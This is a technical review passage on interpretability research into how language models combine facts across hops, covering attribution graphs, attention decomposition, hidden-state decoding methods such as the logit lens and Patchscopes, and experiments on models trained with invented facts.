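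## What the graphs leave out: attention, errors and suppressed features

An attribution graph would have gaps even if the transcoder had a feature for every concept. Because attention is frozen, the edges show what information moved between positions, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that they omit any effect a feature has on where the model attends.

### What moved, but not why

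Ameisen and colleagues say this omission makes the graph "essentially useless" on many prompts. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and answers "B". The graph attributes this answer mainly to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", along with a direct path from the letter B in the question. But the model could have copied A or C in the same way. The important step is recognising that 1945 is correct, which the graph doesn't show because that step determines where the model attends.

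This problem matters less for the Dallas prompt because it names only one city. If the prompt also mentioned Oakland and the model answered "Sacramento" by mistake, the graph could show a clear path from Oakland through California, but not why the model attended to Oakland instead of Dallas.

The word "state" may also matter more than the experiments on Haiku suggest. Suppressing the state features left "Austin" at 91%, but attention stayed fixed, so the test couldn't show whether those features help direct attention to Dallas. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" helps direct attention in a similar way in the "National Digital Analytics Group" prompt, although it has very little influence in the graph.

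The omission could be most serious when the prompt contains the facts, as in some of the tests by Detkov and colleagues. Suppose a prompt states that the town of Zorb is in Plim and that the capital of Plim is Quen. To answer a question about Zorb, the model can identify Plim and then attend to the sentence about Plim's capital. Plim determines where the model attends, and attention then moves "Quen" from that sentence. A standard graph could therefore link "Quen" directly to the output and leave out Plim, the bridge entity, even if the transcoder were perfect.

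### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this missing part. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score, and a softmax then turns the scores into the weights of the attention pattern. Leaving out scaling and position, the score is

s = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

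Here x_q is the residual stream at the position that receives information (the query side), and x_k is the residual stream at a position that could supply it (the key side). The matrix W_QK belongs to the head and stays the same for every prompt. Kamath and colleagues use SAEs to write each residual stream vector as a sum of features, a constant offset and an error:

x = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + b + ε

Substituting this for both vectors and multiplying out gives

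s = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ) + terms involving b or ε

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one query-side feature i and one key-side feature j to the attention score. The score is bilinear, so doubling the activations on either side doubles these terms. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers rank them and examine the largest.

On the World War II question, a fairly small set of heads carried the information about option B. Their attention scores came largely from "correct answer" features on the key side interacting with the constant offset and a group of multiple-choice features on the query side. The offset makes these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and the features for having to give a multiple-choice answer strengthen that tendency.

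For example, suppose the offset adds 1 to the score for option B. A query feature has activation 2, and a "correct answer" feature on B has activation 3. Their product through W_QK is 0.5 before scaling by the activations, so the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If the other two options score 0, B's total of 4 gives it about 96% of the attention among the three, compared with about 58% from the offset alone.

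Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results supported it. The extension shows how the model selects an option it has marked as correct, but only part of how it recognises that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question's wording, but error nodes obscure the inputs from other positions.

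### Which heads carried the information

A standard edge also adds up the contributions of all the attention heads between two features. Separating them is difficult because the signal can pass through several heads in a row. At each layer, it can pass through any one head or stay in the residual stream, so in a model with ten heads per layer, there are 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, possible paths across ten layers.

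Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge crosses at most one attention layer, so they can calculate how much each head contributed. But SAEs don't replace the MLPs, so the edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

Explaining how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow required looking at separate attention heads. One set of heads responds when the stated colour fits the banana, and another responds when it doesn't. Replacing some of the "yellow" signal with "red" on the query side shifted attention between the two sets and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out "yellow" from "banana" and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

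Haiku apparently judged the match directly, without first producing the right answer. The same heads also helped it judge whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that it had first computed the sum. Naming a capital is a different task because the model has to produce an answer instead of checking one, but two-hop research still needs evidence that the model actually uses a plausible intermediate step.

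Another case shows why fixed attention can make interventions look stronger. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". Early heads copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", marking Sally as the name of an aunt. Later heads at the second "Aunt" attend to that name. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these later heads, Haiku predicted common aunt names instead.

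They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, probably because other heads normally compensate. The Dallas swaps in Haiku also used frozen attention, so they might have worked less well if attention had been free to change. Birardi and Paulo left attention unfrozen in Gemma and still changed some answers by replacing only the bridge entity.

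A pair's contribution to one score doesn't fully explain the attention pattern, because each position's share of attention also depends on the scores at the other positions. In the invented example, if option C also scored 4, B's share would fall from 96% to about 50% without any change in B's own score. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at every position, but they have to look for important suppressing effects by hand. They also leave the influence of word order for future work. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies a softmax to simulated scores between features to estimate how a feature would divide its attention among all the others. In a real prompt, however, attention is divided among positions, each with many active features.

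### Replacing or decomposing attention layers

Researchers could also replace attention layers with something more readable, as transcoders do for MLPs. *Progress on Attention* describes early attempts at Anthropic, in which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate one of the model's own attention layers. Some of the new heads were readable, but the results were messy and the team couldn't solve the training problems.

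Multi-token transcoders, whose features can move information between positions using a mixture of the model's heads, were more successful. Restricting each feature to one head required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that models spread some attention behaviours over several heads, much as superposition spreads concepts over neurons. But these transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise.

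*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) introduces low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which replaces an attention layer with many small units, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these units carry out cleaner versions of known behaviours, such as copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has combined Lorsa with transcoders to produce graphs with separate attention nodes. Selecting one of these nodes shows the query and key features that contribute most to where it attends.

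*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a Dallas graph with these nodes, and the tool behind it works on Qwen3-1.7B. Readers can use the graph itself to investigate why "is" attends to "Dallas". But the announcement doesn't include interventions, so it adds no new evidence about how much the answer depends on Texas.

Another option is to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original, with a small remainder. They train the pieces so that the output barely changes when any combination of the pieces judged unnecessary for an input is removed, even the most damaging combination that an adversarial search finds. This requirement is stricter than reproducing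 a layer's output, and it should make the decomposition less likely to include steps that the model doesn't use.

The pieces can span several attention heads. One pair accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens across most heads in a layer, and removing its query-side piece greatly reduced that attention. But the model has only four layers and 67 million parameters, far fewer than the models in the Dallas studies. The attribution graphs also use gradients, which can mislead when a softmax already puts nearly all its weight on one position.

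A third approach retrains the model to simplify its attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes most attention connections. To account for 90% of the attribution on an edge, researchers needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in ordinary GPT-2. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it describes the retrained model, which may not combine facts the way the original does.

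### Error nodes: causes without causes

An error node has no incoming edges, so the graph can't show where its signal came from. In an extreme case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request in scrambled spelling for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Errors remain substantial on ordinary text. The best CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base had an average replacement score of 0.62 over 100 prompts, compared with 0.58 for PLTs with the same number of active features. So even with the CLT, about 38% of the influence on the output came from error nodes. Completeness scores were about 0.90 for the CLT and 0.89 for the PLTs, so the errors were small at each step but built up along the paths.

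In a two-hop question, a missing feature can leave the bridge entity out of the graph's chain. If the transcoder behind the invented Dallas graph from earlier had no Texas feature, the original MLP would still produce the Texas signal, but the graph would assign it to an error node. All the other edges would stay the same.

| Quantity | With a Texas feature | Texas signal in an error node |
|---|---|---|
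| Influence of "Dallas" | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| Influence of "capital" | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Influence of error nodes | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Replacement score | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The influence of "Dallas" drops by five-sixths because its path through Texas no longer connects to the output. The remaining sixth runs entirely through the shortcut. In the graph, Dallas would therefore appear to matter little and to act only by direct association, even though the model still relies mainly on Texas.

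Losing the bridge entity to an error node lowers the replacement score, so a low score is a reason to distrust an apparent shortcut. A high score doesn't prove that the shortcut is real, because the score can stay high when steps are merged, as described in the previous section.

Long chains are especially likely to be missing a feature. If a transcoder had a 5% chance of lacking any given feature, a path of seven features would be complete only about 70% of the time. This is one reason to prefer CLT graphs, which have shorter paths.

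Graphs built from the model's own neurons have no error nodes, so they avoid such breaks. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders need fewer active units to reach a given replacement score.

### Features that were switched off

Standard graphs also leave out inactive features, because a feature with zero activation has no outgoing edges. But the model may give an answer only because something has switched off a feature that would have prevented it.

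Lindsey and colleagues found such a case when they asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name it doesn't recognise. When Haiku continues a text about Batkin, it makes up an answer, such as pickleball. In a conversation, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

In the graph for the apology, sport features push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features receive direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so Haiku seems to treat a question as unanswerable by default. "Unknown name" features add to this effect, and they too seem to activate for any name unless something suppresses them.

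When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, the "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker. Features for Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. An ordinary graph for "basketball" shows how the model chose the sport, but if the "can't answer" features are fully off, the graph doesn't show why the model answered rather than declining.

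Researchers can still trace an inactive feature if they know which one to include, because its incoming edges add up to its pre-activation. For example, a "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 2 might get +5 from the conversation format and −4 from "known entity" features. Its pre-activation would be 1, so it would stay off. Without the −4, it would activate with a value of 5.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit on questions about sports and on requests to name a paper by a particular researcher.

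| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | activate "known answer" features | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | suppress "known answer" features | Haiku sometimes answers "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | activate "unknown name" features | not enough to make Haiku refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson | activate "known answer" features | Haiku makes up an answer instead of declining |
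| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | suppress "known answer" features | Haiku eventually declines instead of naming the wrong paper |

The changes in both directions are good evidence that these features influence whether Haiku attempts an answer. But the third result contradicts the simplest version of the account, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

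Familiarity with a name can lead to a false answer. Haiku, for example, credited Karpathy with a famous deep learning paper he didn't write. Some "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, even though it couldn't correctly name one of his papers.

A two-hop question could cause the same mistake if the model recognises the starting entity, switches off its "can't answer" features and then guesses because it doesn't know the second fact. Nobody has shown this happening in the two-hop experiments described here, but it would explain some confident wrong answers. The Dallas graph isn't a good place to look for it. That prompt was a sentence to complete rather than a question in a conversation, so the default refusal probably played little part.

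Graphs can show some suppression. When Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question in Qwen3 32B, they found a group of neurons that suppresses the names of states, which could help the model avoid answering "Texas" instead of "Austin". This group appears in the graph because its neurons are active, whereas the "can't answer" features disappear because they are themselves suppressed.

A transcoder for Haiku has millions of inactive features on any prompt, so adding them all to the graph would make it unreadable. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing paired prompts, such as the questions about Jordan and Batkin, and examining features that are active on at least one of them. Researchers can then find the "can't answer" features on the Batkin prompt and trace what suppresses them on the Jordan prompt. But the method depends on choosing a good pair and can miss a feature that is inactive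 on both prompts. Another idea is to remove active features one at a time and see which inactive ones become active.

A useful pair of two-hop questions would share the second hop but start from different entities. The model would answer one and decline the other, despite having learned both facts in each chain. Comparing them could show whether, on the declined question, the model failed to find the bridge entity, or found it but did not suppress the "can't answer" features.

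## Decoding hidden states: does the intermediate fact come first?

A transcoder can miss the bridge entity or merge it with another feature, so methods that don't need a transcoder are useful. Researchers were decoding models' hidden states to look for bridge entities in 2024, before Ameisen and colleagues published their graphs. A hidden state is the residual stream vector at one layer and one token position. If "Texas" becomes readable at "Dallas" in layer 8, and "Austin" at "is" in layer 15, this suggests the model takes the two hops in order.

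### Three ways to read or move a hidden state

A model normally turns only its last hidden state into scores for the next token. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied the same step to the earlier layers of GPT-2, a technique known as the logit lens:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h(ℓ)))

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is the matrix that produces the logits. The result is what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. In GPT-2, the readings from early layers were sometimes nonsense. In later layers they became words of roughly the right kind, and they often came close to the final prediction long before the last layer. The method works because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the vectors tend to keep the same format.

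Failing to find a word with the logit lens is weak evidence that the model lacks it. GPT-2 correctly predicted that a text would repeat the word "plasma", but the lens showed the word at that position only in the last layers. The model must have kept it available somewhere until then.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, had the model describe its own hidden states. They copied a hidden state into a second run, on a prompt designed to bring out what the state encodes. One prompt gave examples like "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ended with the placeholder "x". They replaced the hidden state of "x" with the one they wanted to read. If the model then wrote about Texas, for example, they counted Texas as decoded.

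The logit lens is a special case of Patchscopes in which the copied state goes straight into the last layer. Patchscopes can also read early layers, where the logit lens often fails. For example, given states from successively later layers at the last word of "Alexander the Great", the model described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers of the second run can add information. A state that encodes Texas and a request for its capital might be decoded as "Austin" only because the second run retrieved the answer.

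In the third method, activation patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one prompt or layer to another while the model answers the question, and check whether the answer changes. Copying from a prompt about Oakland to one about Dallas tests whether the copied state determines the capital. Copying from layer 20 to layer 8 of the same prompt lets the model process the state again with layers it has already used. A change in the answer shows that something in the state matters, but not necessarily the bridge entity, because the state contains many other things.

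### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

In their February 2024 study with the "Superstition" example, Yang and colleagues tested the two hops separately on 45,595 prompts of 52 types. They used Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

For the first hop, they used the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", or "the singer of" with "a plagiarist of". If the model identifies the singer, that log probability should be higher for the original description than for the altered ones. Changing the relation is the harder test, because the song title remains and could raise the probability of Stevie Wonder's name by itself.

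For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased this score and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how often each test succeeded at its best layer.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
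| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Larger models were better at recalling the bridge entity but no better at using it. The second-hop test is also lenient, since it counts any improvement, however small.

In the 7B model, both hops succeeded on the same prompt up to 46% of the time when the song changed, compared with 25% by chance. If the two hops succeeded independently, the expected rate would be about 45% (0.71 × 0.64). The comparison is rough because the best layers may differ between tests, but it suggests that the model was no better at using the bridge entity on prompts where it recalled that entity than on prompts where it didn't.

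As in the behavioural tests, the averages combine question types with very different success rates. For questions about who is president of the country with a given national anthem, each hop succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three models.

### When the second hop comes too late

For *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. Their example asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They removed a question like this if a model could still answer it without the song title or without the words "the performer of". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

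They used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity (John Lennon) at the last token of the starting entity and for the answer (Yoko Ono) at the last token of the prompt. These are the results for three of the models, with the average layer at which each name first appeared.

| Model | Model's answer | Bridge at starting entity | Correct answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 32 layers | right | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
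| | wrong | 46%, layer 11.9 | 40%, layer 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, 80 layers | right | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| | wrong | 57%, layer 29.2 | 50%, layer 35.9 |
| Pythia 12B, 36 layers | right | 73%, layer 5.0 | 77%, layer 13.5 |
| | wrong | 61%, layer 6.3 | 52%, layer 17.2 |

In all six models, the bridge entity could be decoded at the starting entity in an earlier layer than the answer could be decoded at the end of the prompt. In four of the six, the bridge entity appeared in a later layer when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes identifies the bridge entity too late, after the layers that store the second fact.

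At the last token, however, Llama 3 70B's answer became readable at layer 30.7 on average, before the bridge entity at layer 35.2. The model might not need John Lennon's name at that position if attention has already brought over enough information about him to find his spouse. But the two averages cover different sets of questions, since each includes only cases where Patchscopes found the relevant name.

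To test their explanation, the researchers took a hidden state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the model from there. This method, which they called back-patching, lets a bridge entity that appeared late pass through the layers that store facts. Depending on the model and position, it corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers.

These figures count a question as corrected if patching worked for any pair of layers. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and the researchers say the method isn't practical unless someone can predict which one to use. Some successes may also be luck, which a control could test by trying the same number of patches with states from unrelated questions. Still, the patched state came from the model's own run on the same question, so many of these failures probably weren't due to missing knowledge.

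Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used patching to correct the model's answers to two-step questions. This raised accuracy from 19.6% to 50%, compared with 35.7% when the model wrote out a chain of thought.

### Why models stop at the bridge entity

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, investigated why models often answer with the bridge entity. For example, in the prompt "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", the correct answer is Leopold and the bridge entity is Maria, Mozart's mother. They compared how Llama 2 7B ranked three candidate answers to 568 questions about people. The correct answer ranked first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the starting person's own spouse (Constanze, for Mozart) in 5.3%.

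The word order helps explain the problem. When the model processes "mother", it hasn't yet read "spouse", so its hidden states at that position are the same as in "Mozart's mother is". By the upper layers, these states strongly promote "Maria". Yu and colleagues traced which neurons supported the prediction and found that the "mother" position had much more influence in wrong cases than in correct ones.

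The model copies the information about Maria to the end of the prompt at around layer 28 of 32. The last few layers can still use it to promote "Leopold", but the copied signal promotes "Maria" more strongly. This is partly consistent with the idea of hopping too late. The second lookup happens, but its result is weaker than the bridge entity that triggered it.

The researchers then added a component called back attention, which lets a lower layer read hidden states from higher layers. After they trained it at layer 6, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. Some of the gain may come from training on this kind of question. But in the Mozart example, the component had learned to bring information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the end of the prompt, as the explanation predicts.

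### When the final answer appears before the bridge entity

These studies all used two-hop questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B on longer chains from MQuAKE, a benchmark of two- to four-hop questions that lists every intermediate fact. For the main analysis, they kept only questions where the model got both the full chain and every single fact right.

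Like Biran and colleagues, they used Patchscopes to record the first layer at which each entity appeared. The table compares the first bridge entity, read at the starting entity, with the final answer, read at the last token.

| Model | Hops | Questions | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | layer 4.35 | layer 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | layer 3.60 | layer 5.05 |
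| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | layer 5.37 | layer 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | layer 4.61 | layer 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | layer 4.08 | layer 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | layer 5.61 | layer 4.24 |

On two-hop questions, the first bridge entity became readable at a much earlier layer than the answer in both models. In Llama, this gap almost disappeared at three hops and reversed at four, where the answer became readable at layer 4.24 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. At Llama's last token, the whole chain became readable in reverse order, with the answer first and the first bridge entity last, at layer 19.43.

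If the model has to find each entity before it can look up the next, the answer shouldn't appear before the bridge entities. The clearest reversal of that order comes from one model and one chain length, since GPT-J's averages never show the answer before the first bridge entity.

The order also varies between questions, which averages don't show. In Llama, the answer appeared strictly before the first bridge entity on 37.2% of two-hop questions, 46.0% of three-hop questions and 69.8% of four-hop questions. This inversion is common even at two hops. The percentages cover only questions where Patchscopes found both entities, which was 116 of 275 at four hops.

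### Broad recall followed by selection

Liu and colleagues explain their results with a "recall-and-extract" account, which extends earlier work by Geva and colleagues on single-fact recall. In this account, early MLPs recall many related entities at once, including some from later in the chain. Attention in the upper layers then selects the information relevant to the answer.

Recall can build up over successive layers at one position, or over successive words of the prompt. By the last token, the model has read every relation in the question, so the context alone may suggest an answer before the model has worked through the chain. The researchers compare this early suggestion to intuition. They express the probability of the answer as a sum over possible routes:

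P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question)

One route follows the hops in order, and another recalls the answer directly. Suppose the ordered route has a weight of 0.6 and produces the right answer with probability 0.9, while the direct route has a weight of 0.4 and produces it with probability 0.5. The total probability of a right answer is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. On this view, a shortcut is a case where the direct route contributes most of that total.

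The account can also explain why back-patching works, since putting a later state into an early layer would strengthen recall there. The idea of hopping too late predicts the same improvement, so the back-patching results can't distinguish between the two. The formula can't either, because it is compatible with any division between the routes.

To find out whether early recall affects the answer, the researchers added noise to the starting entity and recorded the resulting hidden states. They then copied these states one at a time into a normal run and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers near the end of the prompt lowered this probability more than disturbing the starting entity did, especially on longer chains. In Llama, disturbing the end of the prompt lowered it much less than disturbing the starting entity did.

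These results fit poorly with the recall-and-extract account. The answer appears early in Llama, but Llama's early states near the end of the prompt matter relatively little. Those states matter more in GPT-J, where on average the answer doesn't appear before the first bridge entity. The experiment is evidence that early processing at the end of the prompt plays a causal role in GPT-J, but it doesn't show that Llama relies on the early answer that Patchscopes finds.

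### How reliable are the early readings?

Patchscopes makes many attempts to find each name. In this set-up, researchers copy the state from each layer into every layer of the second run and generate three continuations each time. For Llama 3 8B, that gives 96 continuations per layer, or 480 over the first five layers. If only one continuation in a thousand mentioned the answer by chance, the chance of at least one false match by layer 5 would be about 38%. The real figure may be lower because continuations from neighbouring layers are probably similar, but false matches can still easily distort the layer at which a name first appears.

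Common names are the most likely to cause false matches. Liu and colleagues note that decoding from early layers can produce frequent entities, such as countries and cities, at random. If longer chains end in such names more often than shorter ones, their answers would seem to appear earlier even if the model reasoned the same way about both.

The researchers tried to remove this noise by discarding the 90% of continuations least similar to the question. On Llama's four-hop questions, this moved the first appearance of the final answer at the last token from layer 4.24 to 5.76, and that of the first bridge entity at the starting entity from 5.61 to 5.93. The answer still appeared in an earlier layer than the bridge entity, but the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17. Filtering had a much larger effect on the answer's first appearance at the starting entity, which moved from layer 4.64 to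 10.26. A second filter, which discarded the least similar 90% separately for each question, left a gap of 0.78 layers at four hops.

Accurately decoding a fact from a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses that fact. In *Hopping Too Late*, Patchscopes decoded the correct answer at the last token for 40% of the questions that Llama 3 8B answered incorrectly. Either Patchscopes' second run supplied the answer, or the hidden state already contained it and the model didn't use it.

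*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a clearer case in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper uses the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for how later layers transform the hidden state on average. When the model read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" was about equally readable whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing the signal for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

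The same researchers found that readings from roughly the first third of their model were noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. Layer 4.24 of 32 is about 13% of the way through Llama. The models and decoding methods differ, but this is another reason to be cautious about such early answers.

### Changing the intermediate entity directly

The Jacobian lens also provides evidence that models use intermediate entities before they produce the answer. In a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the researchers swapped the signal for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

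The signal for "ant" might already include some of the signal for "6", so the researchers compared swapping the intermediate entity with swapping the answer directly. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the intermediate entity before the answer was ready. This supports a route from the intermediate entity to the answer on many two-hop questions, but doesn't rule out a direct route alongside it.

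Intermediate entities can also become readable in order on longer chains, at least in models trained specifically for them. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied small looped models that reuse the same four layers in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* The models had to recall invented facts from their weights because the prompt didn't include them. On six- and twelve-hop chains, the bridge entities became readable in order. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports the same order for two hops in another model trained on invented facts.

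Massoli and colleagues then tested whether one of their models used these entities on ten-hop chains. At a single token position, they replaced only the part of the hidden state that encoded the current entity with the same part from another chain. When they made the replacement at the start of the first five passes, the final answer changed in 79% to 99% of cases to the one the new entity implied. From the second pass onwards, these rates were 68 to 82 percentage points higher than with random changes of the same size.

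When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity by a different route, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases, so the patch seems to carry the identity of the entity and little else that affects the answer. Nobody has yet published an equally specific test of the four-hop MQuAKE questions in Llama.

### What a graph of a four-hop question would have to show

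At two hops, the average decoding order agrees with the Dallas graph, in which Texas features help activate "say Austin" features. But edges in an attribution graph only run forward through the model, so any graph with an edge from a bridge entity to the answer must place the bridge entity first. The graph could be correct even if the answer had also appeared elsewhere in an earlier layer.

Answering "What is the capital of the country containing the birthplace of the author of *Hamlet*?" step by step means going from *Hamlet* to Shakespeare, Stratford-upon-Avon, England and then London. A model might also retrieve London immediately, because Shakespeare worked there and the question asks for a capital. Early London features in a graph therefore wouldn't show which route produced the answer.

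If the model follows the chain, most of the influence on "London" should pass through Shakespeare, Stratford and England in turn. If it relies on early recall, most should run from *Hamlet*, Shakespeare or the word "capital" through early London features to the output, with little passing through Stratford. A mixture is also possible, so the graph would need to show how much each route contributes.

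Researchers would then have to intervene on each route separately. If the model follows the chain, suppressing the early London features while holding the bridge entities fixed should barely affect its answer, and replacing Stratford with Salzburg should change the answer to Vienna. If the model relies on early recall, the first intervention should affect the answer much more, and the second should often leave it as "London".

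A CLT would be a poor choice for this test because it can merge the intermediate steps. Neuron tracing avoids this problem, and Arora and colleagues have already used it on Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to the model Liu and colleagues tested. The test could start with the 275 four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

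## Models trained on invented facts: when two known facts fail to combine

When a pretrained model answers a multi-step question correctly, it may have learned the association between question and answer from a training document. Researchers can check for this by training models on invented facts, because they then know every fact in the training data and which pairs of facts appear combined. A correct answer about a new pair can't have been memorised, and a wrong one can't be due to missing knowledge if the model answers questions about each fact correctly.

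### Why a model needs two copies of a fact

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities. Each entity and relation had its own token. A two-hop question was a starting entity followed by two relations, and the model had to name the final entity. The training data contained every fact on its own, along with many two-hop questions built from only 95% of the facts. The model therefore never saw the other 5% combined with another fact during training.

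After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of its training examples right, but it had never correctly answered more than 9.2% of new questions built from the 95% of facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, accuracy on these new questions was close to 100%. Grokking is the name for such a jump long after a model has memorised its training data. Accuracy on questions that joined two of the set-aside facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

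Wang and colleagues explain the jump by how much the model has to store. With 7.2 two-hop training questions for each usable fact, memorising everything takes about 314,000 entries (40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers). A model that looks up one fact and then another needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 entries. Training penalised large weights, which favours the solution that stores fewer entries, and a stronger penalty made the jump come sooner.

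The second copy is necessary because the two lookups happen at different depths. In the trained model, the lower layers found the bridge entity and the upper layers looked up the second fact. Training pushes the upper layers to store only facts that appear as second hops. A set-aside fact is therefore stored only in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the model finds the bridge entity.

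The same kind of model did learn to compare two entities, for example by age, even when it had seen their ages only as separate facts. It could look up both ages at once in the lower layers, so it needed only one stored copy of each. Greenblatt's tests showed a similar contrast in frontier models, which added two recalled numbers much more reliably than they used a computed number to look up another fact.

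### The "two-hop curse" and its revision

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, by Balesni and colleagues, first appeared in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*. To find out whether the failure also affects large pretrained models, they fine-tuned four of them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented chains. In one chain, Russ's spouse is Hay and Hay's birthplace is Showing. The training data contained the separate facts for every chain, but included the two-hop question and its answer for only 450 of them.

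All four models did well on the 243 held-out questions when they wrote out the steps, but scored at chance when they had to answer immediately.

The revised paper describes cases where the "curse" does not apply. Llama could combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For instance, the researchers trained it on the fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so even a model that combined them perfectly would have scored well below 100%.

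The paper concludes that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one comes from pretraining. But in all 17 of its datasets, the real fact was the second hop, which may be why the models succeeded. Ordinary text probably sometimes uses facts about Scala as second hops, whereas nothing in the fine-tuning data used Hay's birthplace that way. Pairing a real first fact with an invented second one would test this.

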